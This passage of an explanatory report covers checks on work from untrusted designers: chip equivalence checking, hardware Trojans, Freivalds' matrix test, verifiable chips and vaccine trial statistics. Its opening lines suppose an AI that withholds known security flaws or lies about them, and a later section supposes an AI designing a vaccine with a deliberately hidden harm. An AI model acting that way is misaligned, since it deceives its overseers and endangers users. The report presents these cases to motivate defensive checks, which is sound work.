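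Direct questions also make withholding riskier for the AI. If a defender asks whether any outside input can make a particular function write outside its memory, an AI that knows of such an input has to reveal the flaw, refuse to answer or make a false statement that someone may later disprove. It could still claim that a false answer was an honest mistake, unless the defender also requires a proof.

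Defenders can also reduce the harm from unreported flaws by limiting which code an attacker can reach. Help Net Security's *Anthropic finds 94 cases where open-source projects drop security controls without warning* (2026) reports that anyone could reach about 4,500 lines of experimental cryptographic code in OpenSSH before logging in, even if the administrator had excluded that algorithm. Anthropic and OpenSSH's maintainers moved the checks ahead of this code, which helped cut the amount of OpenSSH code reachable before login by about a fifth in a default build. The change didn't depend on anyone finding a flaw in the experimental code, so it protects users even from flaws there that an AI knew about and withheld. The maintainers still had to check the change, and their first version left two gaps.

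## Checking chip designs and manufactured chips

Every check described so far runs on a processor. A proof about a program's machine instructions holds only if the processor carries them out correctly, so a backdoor in the chip could give an attacker control of a fully verified program. A chip's design is a set of files, which defenders can check much as they check software. The manufactured chip is a physical object that usually comes from another company, so defenders have to inspect it or test what it does. They need to find any alteration before they depend on the chip, because no software update can remove it.

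### Who can alter a chip

Engineers or AI systems first write a circuit description, a program-like text that specifies how signals and stored bits change. A synthesis program turns it into a list of gates (small circuits that compute functions such as AND and OR) and the connections between them. Another program positions the gates and wires and produces the layout, a file of geometric shapes. A factory called a foundry forms these shapes in silicon, and a packaging company mounts the chip so that it fits on a circuit board.

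| Stage | Result | Who could alter it | Available check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specification | A statement of what the chip must do | Its authors | Review by people |
| Circuit description | Text | The designers, an AI, suppliers of ready-made blocks | Simulation, property proofs, information-flow checks |
| Synthesis | A list of gates | The synthesis program or whoever runs it | Equivalence checking against the description |
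| Placement and routing | The layout file | The design company or a contractor | Comparison with the gate list, timing checks |
| Manufacture | Silicon | The foundry, or anyone who can change the layout file | Electrical tests, microscopy of samples |
| Packaging and delivery | The finished chip | The packaging company, couriers, resellers | Self-tests, infrared inspection |

*A2* (Yang, Hicks and colleagues, 2016) points out that different teams often carry out these steps, so a rogue engineer at any step could alter the chip. An outsider may also be able to alter it without the foundry's cooperation. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who intercepts the layout file or breaks into the foundry's file storage. The foundry would then manufacture the altered layout by its normal procedures.

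### Comparing the gates with the description

Equivalence checking tests whether the gate list computes the same function as the circuit description. Suppose a chip lets a program use a block of memory under this rule:

```
allow = supervisor or (owner and not locked)
```

The synthesis program might produce these gates:

```
n1    = not locked
n2    = not (owner and n1)
n3    = not supervisor
allow = not (n2 and n3)
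```

The equivalence checker feeds the same three inputs to both versions and adds an output that turns on whenever their results differ. It then uses a solver to check whether any combination of input values can turn that output on. If the solver proves that none can, the two versions always give the same results.

Suppose someone replaces the first gate, an inverter, with a buffer, which passes its signal on unchanged. The first line becomes *n1* = *locked*. The solver finds an input that exposes the change. When *owner* and *locked* are on and *supervisor* is off, the altered gates allow access, contrary to the description.

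Real chips also store bits from one clock cycle to the next. The checker pairs each storage element in the description with its counterpart in the gate list, then proves that both versions compute the same next values from the same current ones. If both start in the same state, their stored values match in every later cycle. Another program extracts the gates and wires from the layout file and compares them with the gate list. With these comparisons, nobody has to trust the synthesis and layout programs, just as a proof about a binary removes the need to trust the compiler.

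### Hidden logic in the description

Equivalence checking can't detect a backdoor that is in the description itself. An author could add a line that turns *supervisor* on whenever a certain register contains one secret 64-bit number. The synthesis program would produce gates that match the description exactly, including that line. Simulation would almost certainly miss the backdoor, as fuzzing does with a similar trigger in software.

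A property proof can find the secret comparison. The designers might require that a program gain supervisor rights only through the operating system's official entry points. They would then have to prove that this property is true when the chip starts and that no clock cycle can make it false. The secret comparison breaks the second condition, and the solver can extract the number from the description and return it as a counterexample. An author could make the number harder to find by checking a hash of it instead. The solver might then run indefinitely, but the designers could reject the description because they would have no proof.

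Information-flow checks look for leaks. The checker compares two copies of the circuit with different secret keys and identical public inputs, and determines whether any output visible to an outsider can ever differ. Because it compares the copies cycle by cycle, it also catches an answer that arrives late for some keys, which a specification of the answer alone would permit. But an encryption chip's output has to depend on its key, so people must list the permitted exceptions, and an author could hide a leak in one of them.

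These proofs cover only the properties that someone wrote down. Neither of the two above would rule out a counter that halts the processor after five years. Processor manuals also leave some instruction codes undefined, so an author can make those codes do anything without contradicting the manual. Reviewers can close that gap by requiring every undefined code to raise an error. These checks work the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the description, as long as the author did not also choose the properties.

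### Alterations at the foundry

A proof about the layout file applies to the chip only if the foundry made the chip from that file. Users cannot confirm this by hashing the chip, as they would a binary. Foundries and their customers test finished chips electrically, but these tests, like software tests, can easily miss a backdoor with a rare trigger.

A hardware Trojan is a malicious alteration of a chip. One kind changes only the dopants, the small amounts of other elements that control how silicon conducts electricity. Georg Becker and three colleagues proposed this kind in a 2013 paper, which is quoted in Threatpost's *Researchers Develop Undetectable Hardware Trojans*. The change effectively fixes a transistor's input at 0 or 1. It adds no gates or wires, so the chip looks normal even beside a known good one.

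Becker's team tried the method on the design of the random number generator in Intel's Ivy Bridge processors. If an alteration holds some of the bits inside such a generator constant, its output can still look random, but an attacker has far fewer encryption keys to try.

Huang (2023), in *Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon*, writes that most forms of inspection, including electron microscopy, would miss a change in dopants. Yang and colleagues say that an electron microscope can reveal such a change if someone strips the chip layer by layer and images all of it. An explanation from Dorschel and colleagues could reconcile these claims. They say that special techniques make dopants visible under the microscope, but that applying them evenly across an entire chip would be difficult and expensive.

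An attacker who changes only dopants is limited to the circuits already on the chip, which makes a complicated trigger hard to build. A simple alteration is more likely to show up in tests. A complicated trigger normally needs hundreds of extra gates, which inspectors are more likely to see.

A2, the attack that Yang and colleagues developed, largely avoids this trade-off. It adds as little as one gate in an empty part of the layout. The gate contains a tiny capacitor that gathers charge when a program causes an unusual pattern of activity and loses it at other times. Once the capacitor is full, it switches the processor's privilege bit, which gives the program control of the machine.

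The researchers had a processor manufactured with this alteration. The attack worked, and none of the ordinary benchmark programs they ran set it off. Checks of the design would not find A2 because the attacker adds it afterwards. Simulating the altered layout would not help much either. The usual tools treat signals as 0 or 1 and ignore gradual changes in charge, and simulating every voltage on the chip would take too long.

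These demonstrations show that such attacks are possible, but not that they are common. *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues, 2014) noted that nobody had yet reported a hardware Trojan in practice. But alterations this hard to detect could exist without anyone reporting them.

### Comparing a chip with its layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well a microscope can detect alterations to chips. They used four chips from successive generations of manufacturing technology, from 90 down to 28 nanometres. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* explains that the researchers could not alter finished chips, so one team changed the layout files instead. It made ten changes at random positions in each chip's file. A second team, which did not know the changes, had to find every place where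 a chip differed from its file.

The second team milled and etched the silicon away from the back of each chip until the lowest layer was visible, then photographed that layer with an electron microscope. Software aligned thousands of images with the layout and cropped out each cell, a standard block that usually contains one or a few gates. It looked for cells where the layout had only filler, and compared all the other cells with reference images of the same cell type.

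| Chip | Cells | Added cells found | Replaced cells found | False alarms | Imaging time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 136 | 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 6 | 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 4 of 4 | 6 of 6 | 15 | 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 4 of 4 | 3 of 6 | 360 | 36 hours |

The team found 37 of the 40 changes and raised 517 false alarms, about one for every 6,600 cells. A person could look through that many images in a day or so. Dust and debris affected 161 cells, and a cleaner laboratory would avoid most of those errors.

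All three missed changes were on the 28-nanometre chip. Puschner and colleagues hoped that better microscopes and algorithms would find such changes. In 2026 Dorschel and colleagues re-examined the published images to see whether the changes were missed because the images were too poor or because the cells really looked alike. They located each cell's vias, the vertical connections that appear as bright spots, and combined up to 50 images of each cell type to remove noise. Then they compared every pair of cell types with the same width but different functions.

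The cells in most pairs were easy to tell apart. But the 28-nanometre chip had five pairs with identical via patterns, and the 90- and 40-nanometre chips had one such pair each. In nearly all of the most similar pairs, one cell computes the opposite of the other. For instance, an inverter can look exactly like a buffer, so the altered memory rule described earlier could pass this inspection.

To show the danger, the researchers designed a version of Ibex, an open-source processor, for the 28-nanometre process. Replacing two inverters with buffers, or two buffers with inverters, made every program run with full privileges. They never manufactured this version, and a simple test would expose it, because any program that tried a forbidden operation would succeed. An attacker who wanted a secret trigger would have to replace many more cells.

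The new method found all 24 replaced cells in the original experiment, including the three that Puschner's team had missed. The original experiment didn't include any of the identical pairs, so this result doesn't cover them. The method also raised more than 5,000 false alarms on the 65-nanometre chip, where it mistook bright flaws in the images for vias.

A designer can remove the problem by leaving the lookalike cells out of the design. For the 28-nanometre Ibex, banning nine cell types increased the area by only 0.013% and the power by only 0.022%. An attacker could still insert a banned cell, but it would no longer look like the cell it replaced. This protects only against swapped cells, so changes to dopants could still go unnoticed. Dorschel and colleagues expect cells to look more alike as chips shrink. However, they studied only one design at 28 nanometres and none of the much finer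 processes now used for the fastest chips.

Designers can also try to make added gates harder to hide, for example by leaving less empty space in the layout. In *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs* (2025), four teams with 23 designers in total competed to harden layouts before manufacture, while three experts kept attacking the layouts.

### How many chips to destroy

This kind of microscopy destroys the chip, so a buyer can inspect only a sample and has to infer the condition of the rest. The formula given earlier for random tests of a program also gives the chance that a random sample includes an altered chip. The table shows this chance for a sample of 300 from a shipment of 10,000.

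| Altered chips in the shipment | Chance that the sample includes one |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 100% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% |
| 100 | 95% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 1 | 3% |

If an attacker changes the layout file, every chip made from that file contains the change, so testing one sample is enough to find it. Sampling is almost useless against an attacker who swaps a single chip on its way to a particular customer, because the buyer would have to destroy half the shipment in testing to have an even chance of finding that chip.

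These figures assume that the inspection always detects an altered chip. If it misses a swapped inverter in one chip, it will probably miss the same swap in all the others, so a larger sample adds little. The buyer also has to choose the sample after delivery, or a dishonest supplier could provide unaltered chips for inspection and altered ones for use.

Large samples are slow to inspect. At 36 hours each, 300 chips would occupy one microscope for about 15 months. The imaged area of the 28-nanometre chip was less than one square millimetre. At the same rate, a single processor of 100 square millimetres would take about five months.

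### Looking through a chip in place

Huang wants people to be able to inspect the actual chip in their device without removing it. Silicon becomes transparent to infrared light at wavelengths of about 1,000 to 1,100 nanometres, and an ordinary digital camera can detect some of that light with its infrared filter removed. Huang shines an infrared lamp on the back of a chip and photographs the reflection from the lowest metal layer. The chip needs a package that leaves the back of the silicon exposed, which is common in mobile devices.

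The pictures show memory blocks, converters and large areas of logic, but not individual gates, because one pixel covers more than a micron and a gate on a 28-nanometre chip is about 0.8 microns tall. The method can therefore reveal a counterfeit with different contents or a large extra circuit, but not a change in dopants, an inverter replaced by a buffer, or a single added gate such as A2.

Huang proposes combining the pictures with a self-test in which the chip computes a checksum from its internal state. A small alteration might make the checksum wrong. An attacker could add circuitry that supplies the right answer, but Huang roughly estimates that a well-designed test would force this circuitry to be large enough to see in the pictures. Huang did not build such a chip. A2 might pass both checks, because it changes nothing until a program triggers it.

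The user also needs to know what the chip should look like, which is easiest when its design is public. But Yang and colleagues note that a public specification also makes it easier for attackers to work out which wires and stored bits to target.

Split manufacturing takes the opposite approach and hides part of the design from the foundry. An advanced foundry makes the transistors and the lowest wires, and a trusted one adds the upper wires, which are larger and so can often be made with older equipment. The first foundry sees the gates but not all the connections, so an attacker there has more trouble finding the gate that controls supervisor rights. However, layout programs usually place connected gates close together, so an attacker can guess many of the missing wires. An attacker who only wants to break the chip may not need to understand the design at all. The two foundries also have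 to align their work precisely.

### Checking a matrix product with random numbers

A defender can also check the chip's answers instead of examining the chip. For some computations, checking an answer takes much less work than repeating the computation. One example is multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), which makes up most of the work of running a language model. The computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds published a simple test for checking the result of a matrix multiplication in the 1970s.

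Suppose a chip receives matrices *A* and *B* and returns *C*, which it claims is their product. The checker picks a vector *r*, a column of random zeros and ones. It multiplies *B* by *r*, multiplies the result by *A*, and compares this with *C* times *r*:

```
accept if A × (B × r) = C × r
```

If *C* is correct, the two sides are always equal. Here is an example with one wrong number, where the chip returned 51 instead of 50:

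```
A = 1 2     B = 5 6     correct product = 19 22     C = 19 22
    3 4         7 8                       43 50         43 51
```

| Random vector *r* | *A* × (*B* × *r*) | *C* × *r* | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | Accept |
| (1, 0) | (19, 43) | (19, 43) | Accept |
| (0, 1) | (22, 50) | (22, 51) | Reject |
| (1, 1) | (41, 93) | (41, 94) | Reject |

Half of the vectors expose the error. For matrices of any size, at least half always do. Let *D* be the difference between the true product and *C*. If *C* is wrong, *D* has at least one entry that is not zero. Call it *d*, and suppose it is in column *j*. The test compares the two sides row by row, and in the row that contains *d*, they differ by

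```
d × r_j + (terms that do not involve r_j)
```

Changing *r_j* from 0 to 1 changes this sum by *d*, whatever the other random numbers are. The sum can therefore be zero for at most one of the two values, so a wrong product fails the test at least half the time. If the checker repeats the test 20 times with fresh random numbers, a wrong product passes all 20 with probability at most 1 in 2^20, about one in a million. Choosing each number from about a million values instead of two gives the same assurance in a single test.

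Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows and columns in the usual way takes a billion multiplications. Each test takes three million, so 20 tests take 60 million, about a seventeenth as many. With 10,000 rows and columns, 20 tests take less than a hundredth as many multiplications as computing the product.

The chip must deliver *C* before it has access to the random numbers. If it had access to them earlier and they were (1, 0), it could put anything in the second column and still pass the check. Rounding can make the two sides differ slightly even when the chip works correctly. The checker therefore has to tolerate small differences, and a hostile chip could hide small errors among them. Whole-number arithmetic avoids this problem because it needs no rounding.

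### A slow trusted chip that checks a fast one

In *Verifiable ASICs* (ASICs are chips designed for one task), Wahby, Howald and colleagues (2016) extend this idea to other computations. They start from the fact that only five countries at the time had foundries that could make top-end chips. India's own technology was 25 years old and, by a measure that combines chip area and energy use, about 100 million times worse than the best.

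Such a country could order a fast chip from a foreign foundry and make a slow one at home to check it. The fast chip, called the prover, returns each answer with a proof that it is correct. The slow chip, called the verifier, accepts or rejects the answer.

In the Zebra system, people first express the computation as layers of additions and multiplications, where each layer uses the results of the one before. Checking the final layer directly would mean redoing the work, so the verifier uses random questions to turn a claim about that layer into a claim about the layer before it. A false claim almost always leads to another false claim. The verifier repeats this step until the claim is only about the original inputs, which it has and can check the claim against.

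The arithmetic uses whole numbers modulo a large prime *p*. With *d* layers of *G* operations each and an output of |*y*| numbers, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong answer is below

```
(log |y| + 5 × d × log G) / p
```

where the logarithms are to base 2. For 20 layers of 1,024 operations, 1,024 output numbers and a prime near 2^61, this is less than one in a thousand trillion. The bound holds however powerful the prover is and whatever strategy it uses. It also doesn't matter how someone altered the prover, so the method catches wrong answers from changed dopants, swapped cells or an A2 gate equally well.

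In general-purpose systems of this kind, producing a proof took at least 100,000 times as much work as the computation itself, and usually more than 10 million times. Zebra uses a method that takes less work, and the foreign chip's efficiency can make up for the remaining overhead. The fair baseline is a trusted slow chip that does the whole computation alone. In the researchers' hardware models, Zebra beat this baseline only when the fast chip's technology was more than a decade ahead and the computation consisted naturally of tens of thousands of additions and multiplications. Even then, it was only two to three times better on one common operation in cryptography and about twice as good on another. Compared with using the foreign chip unchecked, Zebra's overhead was very high.

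Zebra's accounting also leaves out the work of preparing data for the verifier. A trusted machine must prepare this data in advance, and Zebra's operator receives it on hard drives delivered at regular intervals. *Full Accounting for Verifiable Outsourcing* (Wahby, Ji and colleagues, 2017), by some of the same researchers, calls this a "preposterous assumption". With the preparation counted, their next system, Giraffe, breaks even when the chip runs about 30 copies of the same computation on different inputs. Giraffe can also handle computations 500 times larger than Zebra could.

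Both systems suit repetitive arithmetic far better than the work of an ordinary processor, which constantly compares values and looks things up in memory. For that work, a defender could buy chips from two foundries and compare the chips' outputs. This is simpler, but it fails if the foundries collude or the same attacker compromises both.

### Correct answers from a hostile chip

A chip can compute every answer correctly, pass all of these tests, and still leak secrets, such as an encryption key, through small changes in its power use or radio emissions. Wahby and colleagues therefore assume that the prover can communicate only with the verifier. Isolating it might require separate power supplies and shielding, and they acknowledge that blocking every hidden channel is a research problem in itself. It is safest to give the prover no secrets, but that rules out many of the tasks for which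 people want secure chips.

The chip could also work correctly for years and then stop. Steffen Becker, one of the researchers in Bochum, warns that in extreme cases an attacker could use hardware Trojans to shut down parts of a telephone network at the push of a button. A verifier would detect the failure at once but could not supply the missing answers. An operator who cannot tolerate an outage needs a backup for essential services, such as a slower chip from a trusted foundry. Spare chips from the same batch might not help, because the same signal could stop them too.

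## Testing vaccines and other biological defences

Researchers test a new vaccine by giving it to cells, animals and finally people, and measuring what happens. They need these tests because no model of the human body is good enough to prove that a vaccine is safe, whereas engineers can prove that a chip's gates match its description before a foundry makes the chip. The tests work the same way whether a person or an AI designed the vaccine, so regulators can already judge a design without trusting its designer.

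### From a design to a human trial

An antibody is a protein that attaches to a target such as a virus and can stop it from infecting cells. To test an AI-designed antibody, a laboratory first makes the protein and checks whether it attaches to the virus. It then mixes the protein with the virus and counts how many cells become infected.

Many designs fail at these early stages. *Broad Neutralizing Antibodies Against SARS-CoV-2* describes MAGE, a language model from Vanderbilt University Medical Center that writes antibody sequences. The researchers made 20 antibodies that MAGE had designed to target the part of the COVID-19 virus that attaches to human cells, and nine bound to it. The review highlights two that neutralised several variants of the virus.

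An antibody fragment can attach to a virus without stopping it. *Venezuelan Equine Encephalitis Virus* reports a test of eight AI-designed antibody fragments against that virus. Several attached to inactivated virus particles, but the two best had only a modest effect on live virus.

One laboratory test can be used to check designs from many sources. *Validation and analysis of 12,000 AI-driven CAR-T designs* describes a competition in which teams from 42 countries used AI to design 12,000 small proteins meant to make immune cells respond to CD20, a protein targeted in cancer treatment. The organisers put the designs into immune cells and measured which cells multiplied in response to CD20. They didn't need to know how a team had made its designs or whether its predictions were honest. Only 707 designs (about 6%) worked, and teams' success rates ranged from 0.6% to 38.4%.

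Researchers can also check that a protein has the shape its designer intended. *Applications of Artificial Intelligence in Biotech Drug Discovery and Product Development* describes AI-designed antibodies whose structure, under an electron microscope, differed from the computer model by 0.9 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom. This check shows that the protein matches the design, but not that the design is safe.

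Animal studies come next. They can reveal harms that tests on isolated cells cannot, but animals and people often react differently. Researchers therefore test the product in a few dozen healthy volunteers (Phase 1), mainly to look for common side effects and measure the immune response. Larger trials test whether it prevents disease. In a randomised trial, chance decides who receives the vaccine, so the groups should be alike in other respects. A large difference in illness between them is then probably due to the vaccine. If someone other than the designer controls the assignment, the designer cannot influence the result by choosing healthier people for the vaccine.

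Diagnostic tests are easier to check. A laboratory can hide the labels on samples from people known to be infected or uninfected, run the test, and count the mistakes.

### The first AI-designed vaccine in people

A vaccine against sarbecoviruses, the group that includes the viruses behind SARS and COVID-19, has completed a Phase 1 trial. According to Technology Networks' *AI Vaccine Research Surges as the First AI-Designed Vaccine Enters Trials*, it is the first vaccine with a key component designed entirely by AI to be tested in people. Researchers at the University of Cambridge and its spin-out company DIOSynVax used machine learning to analyse the genetic sequences of known sarbecoviruses and design one protein intended to train the immune system against the whole group.

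In the trial, 39 healthy volunteers aged 18 to 50 received the vaccine. BioSpace's *AI-Designed Universal Coronavirus Vaccine Clears First Human Trial* reports no serious adverse events. But the immune response was modest and varied between volunteers. Neutralising antibodies against the Delta and Omicron variants rose slightly, and there was little activity against the original COVID-19 virus or the SARS virus. All the volunteers had already received COVID-19 vaccines, and many infections were circulating at the time, so it is hard to tell how much of the response came from the new vaccine.

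The lead scientist, Jonathan Heeney, had said in a press release that the team's vaccines would keep protecting people as viruses mutate. The trial does not yet support that claim, and its researchers plan a larger trial. Checking by experiment should work this way, because measurements count for more than the designer's confidence.

### The rule of three

A trial in which nobody suffers a particular harm can still only limit how common that harm is. If a vaccine causes the harm in a fraction *p* of recipients, the chance that all *n* recipients in a trial escape is (1 − *p*)^*n*, as with random tests of a program. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean result, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

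```
(1 − p)^n = 0.05
n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3
p is about 3 / n, because ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small
```

Statisticians use the rule of three to estimate how common a harm could be when no one in a trial suffers it. If none of 20,000 recipients suffers the harm, the 95% upper bound on its rate is about 3/20,000, or 1 in 6,700. If the true rate were higher, at least one case would occur in more than 95% of trials of this size.

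| Recipients in the trial, none harmed | Upper bound on the rate | Possible cases if a million people receive the vaccine |
|---|---|---|
| 39 | About 1 in 13 | 77,000 |
| 1,000 | About 1 in 330 | 3,000 |
| 20,000 | About 1 in 6,700 | 150 |

The bound is only an upper limit, and the true rate may well be zero. But the sarbecovirus trial, with 39 volunteers, was too small to rule out a serious harm that affects one recipient in 20.

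Large trials can miss rare harms. The COVID-19 vaccine from Oxford and AstraZeneca caused a dangerous clotting disorder in very roughly one recipient in 100,000, and regulators identified it only in 2021, after millions of people had received the vaccine. At that rate, a trial with 20,000 recipients would have had about an 18% chance of including at least one case.

The rule also assumes that the harm never happens without the vaccine. Suppose a heart condition affects one person in 1,000 during a trial even without the vaccine, so that about 20 cases appear among 20,000 unvaccinated people. If the vaccine causes five more, there will be about 25 cases among 20,000 vaccinated people. Chance could easily produce a gap that small, so the trial would probably miss a harm to one recipient in 4,000.

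The bound for a particular group can be much weaker than the bound for everyone in the trial. If 2% of the 20,000 recipients have a certain kidney disease, that group has only 400 people, and its bound is about 1 in 130. The trial gives no direct bound for people it excluded, often young children and pregnant women. It also gives no bound on harms that appear after the researchers stop following the participants.

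### When the designer might want to cause harm

If the designer is honest, past experience makes these gaps less worrying. Most known side effects of vaccines appear within weeks, so a trial that follows people for several months will probably catch the common ones. But trial plans are often public, and a hostile designer might use them to look for a harm that the trial would not detect. The rule of three still limits how often the harm could have occurred in the people and period studied, but past experience no longer gives much reassurance about everything else, and the same problem arises with backdoors in software.

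Such a plan is much harder to carry out in biology than in software. A designer would have to predict, without many human experiments, an effect in the human body that medical researchers cannot predict. In the competition with 12,000 designs, even the best team failed more than 60% of the time at producing one effect that a laboratory could measure directly. This makes an AI-designed vaccine with a deliberately hidden harm unlikely today, but it is weaker evidence about future systems.

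Several precautions reduce the risk without requiring anyone to trust the designer. The most useful is to limit how much of the product is new. *Broad Neutralizing Antibodies Against SARS-CoV-2* describes GUIDE, a method from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory that repaired an antibody that had lost its effect on the Omicron variant. The work took three weeks. The best version differed from the original by only four amino acids, the units that make up a protein, and was about 100 times as potent against two forms of Omicron. Reviewers can compare such an antibody with one that doctors already understand, much as they can review a short patch more thoroughly than a rewritten program. Even a small change can have unexpected effects, though, so the new version still needs testing.

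A regulator can also have one independent laboratory make the product from the approved genetic sequence and another laboratory sequence samples from the factory. Like rebuilding software from its source code, these checks can show whether the product matches the approved design, but they will not reveal a harm in the design itself. Manufacturers also test batches for identity, strength, purity and contamination. Without such controls, a trial's results might not apply to the doses that people later receive.

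Finally, health authorities can give the vaccine to gradually larger groups and keep comparing illness among vaccinated and unvaccinated people. Among a million recipients, a harm that affects one in 100,000 should cause about ten cases, which doctors can notice if the illness is otherwise very rare. But nobody can withdraw a vaccine from people who have already received it. If a harm takes five years to appear and authorities vaccinate the whole population within one year, everyone will have received the vaccine before the harm appears.

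### A vaccine trial during an Ebola outbreak

In 2026 an Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo tested how quickly these checks can be done. The ICIR's *WHO declares Ebola outbreak in DRC, Uganda global emergency* reports that on 15 May a laboratory in Kinshasa found the Bundibugyo virus, which causes a form of Ebola, in eight of 13 blood samples. No vaccine against this virus had been approved.

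Scientists at the University of Oxford already had a way to make a Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine. They used the carrier virus from the Oxford/AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine and gave it the genetic instructions for a Bundibugyo protein, according to Gavi's *The world’s first Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine has entered human trials*. Doctors therefore knew a good deal about the carrier's side effects, including rare blood clots. Xinhua's *First volunteer vaccinated in world's first Bundibugyo ebolavirus vaccine trial* (2026) reports that the project went from concept to clinical testing in eight weeks. The Serum Institute of India made about 620,000 doses within two weeks, according to Reuters' *UK begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine* (2026), before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked.

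Oxford announced the first vaccination on 24 July, in a Phase 1 trial planned for 50 healthy adults. A trial of whether the vaccine prevents disease began about 18 weeks later, on 30 November. In that time, confirmed cases in the DRC rose from just over 2,500 (Premium Times, *CEPI begins first human trial of Bundibugyo Ebola vaccine*) to more than 12,100 (CEPI, *First vaccine designed for Bundibugyo ebolavirus begins efficacy testing in DRC*, 2026). CEPI funds the vaccine's development.

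Checking caused only part of the delay. The trial, called Tumaini, had to be set up in a region with armed violence and did not begin until 23 October. Still, faster vaccine design helps much less if trials take as long as before. Even an AI that had designed this vaccine instantly could have saved only part of the first eight weeks, which also included manufacturing.

The later checks were also more independent of the designers. Oxford's vaccine group leads the British Phase 1 trial, and a research unit in Uganda leads another early trial. An independent advisory group convened by the World Health Organization (WHO) reviewed the results before recommending the vaccine for Tumaini, and the Congolese regulator approved its entry. Congo's national biomedical research institute and the University of Antwerp lead Tumaini.

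Tumaini enrols contacts of people with confirmed infections, an approach known as ring vaccination. Because contacts are at high risk, a trial needs far fewer participants to measure protection. If 3% of unvaccinated contacts become ill, a vaccine that prevents 80% of cases would leave about six ill among 1,000 vaccinated contacts and 30 among 1,000 unvaccinated ones. If the risk were one in 10,000, as it might be for the general public, each group would need 300,000 people to produce the same numbers of cases.

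The smaller trial is much worse at finding rare harms. If none of its 1,000 recipients suffers a particular serious harm, the true rate of that harm could still be 1 in 330. That risk may be acceptable for contacts. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) reports that about 48% of confirmed patients had died by early October, so an unvaccinated contact in this example has about a 1 in 70 chance of dying. Someone with a 1 in 10,000 risk of infection has only about a 1 in 21,000 chance of dying, so the same trial would be poor grounds for vaccinating them.

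Researchers saved some time by testing Ervebo, a vaccine that had already passed most of its safety checks. Ervebo protects against a related Ebola virus, and WFTV's *Testing of Ebola vaccine begins in Congo* reports that laboratory and animal tests suggest it may also offer some protection against Bundibugyo. It entered the Tumaini trial more than five weeks before Oxford's vaccine. But when the trial began, WHO's director of science expected results to take several months, according to Yeni Şafak's *DRC begins trial testing Ebola jab against Bundibugyo*.

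Overlapping the stages saves time too. allAfrica's *Uganda Launches Africa's First MMA Ebola Vaccine Trial Amid Outbreak* describes a Phase 1 trial of another Bundibugyo vaccine, made by Moderna, that will follow about 224 volunteers, including children as young as one, for about a year. The vaccine is due to enter Tumaini long before that year is over. If it causes a harm that takes ten months to appear, many of Tumaini's participants will have received it before the Ugandan researchers find out.

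## Acting before a check can finish

A company under attack may have only minutes to isolate a machine, block traffic, revoke a key or install an emergency fix, whereas a regulator can make everyone wait for a vaccine trial. The company's actions become less useful the longer they take to check, but a wrong one can do more damage than the attack.

### How long defenders have

*Attackers weaponise public research within minutes* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports the security company CrowdStrike's finding that attackers exploited 91% of flaws that had public attack code within 48 hours. The fastest attack began 35 minutes after publication. In another case, attackers slightly modified a tool meant to detect a flaw in cPanel, a program for managing websites, and used it in widespread attacks.

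The 91% probably covers only flaws that attackers exploited at some point. *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that Google saw attacks on 0.23% of the flaws disclosed in 2026. Most fixes can therefore wait for a proper check, but defenders often can't tell in advance which ones. An AI agent found one flaw that couldn't wait, in BeyondTrust's remote-access software. One group of attackers was using it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups were within a week.

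Other companies count differently and get different times. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) takes its headline figure from the security company Rapid7. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) covers 332 exploited flaws, of which 36% were attacked within a day of publication and another 27% within a week. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026) is less alarming. Of 495 flaws newly known to be exploited in the first half of the year, attackers had used 23% on or before the day of publication, down from 29% in 2025. The median was 80 days, partly because the list includes old flaws, some public for more than four years.

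Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds* reports Google's figures for the mean time from patch to exploitation, which fell from 63 days in 2018 to an estimated −7 days in 2025. On average, then, attacks in 2025 began a week before the patch. A few flaws that attackers used secretly for months could lower this mean a lot, so it doesn't contradict VulnCheck's median.

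Attackers who are already inside a network leave even less time. Security Boulevard's *CrowdStrike Analysis Paints Worsening Cybersecurity Picture* (2026) reports that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to move from the first machine they entered to another (the "breakout time"). Many intruders also pass their access to a second group, such as a ransomware gang. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, reports that the median time before this hand-off fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025, because the first group now often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

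The table compares these times with the checks described in earlier sections.

| Check | Time needed | Fast enough for |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm that an action fits rules fixed in advance | Under a second | Isolating a machine before the attacker moves on |
| Fuzz a patched program briefly | 10 minutes | Most emergency fixes |
| Recheck finished proofs | 22 minutes for Philipp's 20 packages | Most emergency fixes |
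| Have maintainers confirm a well-documented flaw | A few hours | Many emergency fixes |
| Write a new proof | 96 hours for one compiler stage, four weeks for part of Signal | Flaws that attackers have not yet noticed |

A person can rarely review a decision to isolate a machine before it must take effect. An emergency patch can usually wait for quick tests, but many bad patches pass them.

Most organisations would also gain little by skipping the check. Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that organisations took a median of 43 days to patch a flaw fully, and had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws that the American government lists as known to be exploited. A six-hour check would add less than 1% to those 43 days. Checking speed matters mainly to organisations that can install a fix within hours, and to suppliers whose updates install automatically.

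### Working out whether to wait

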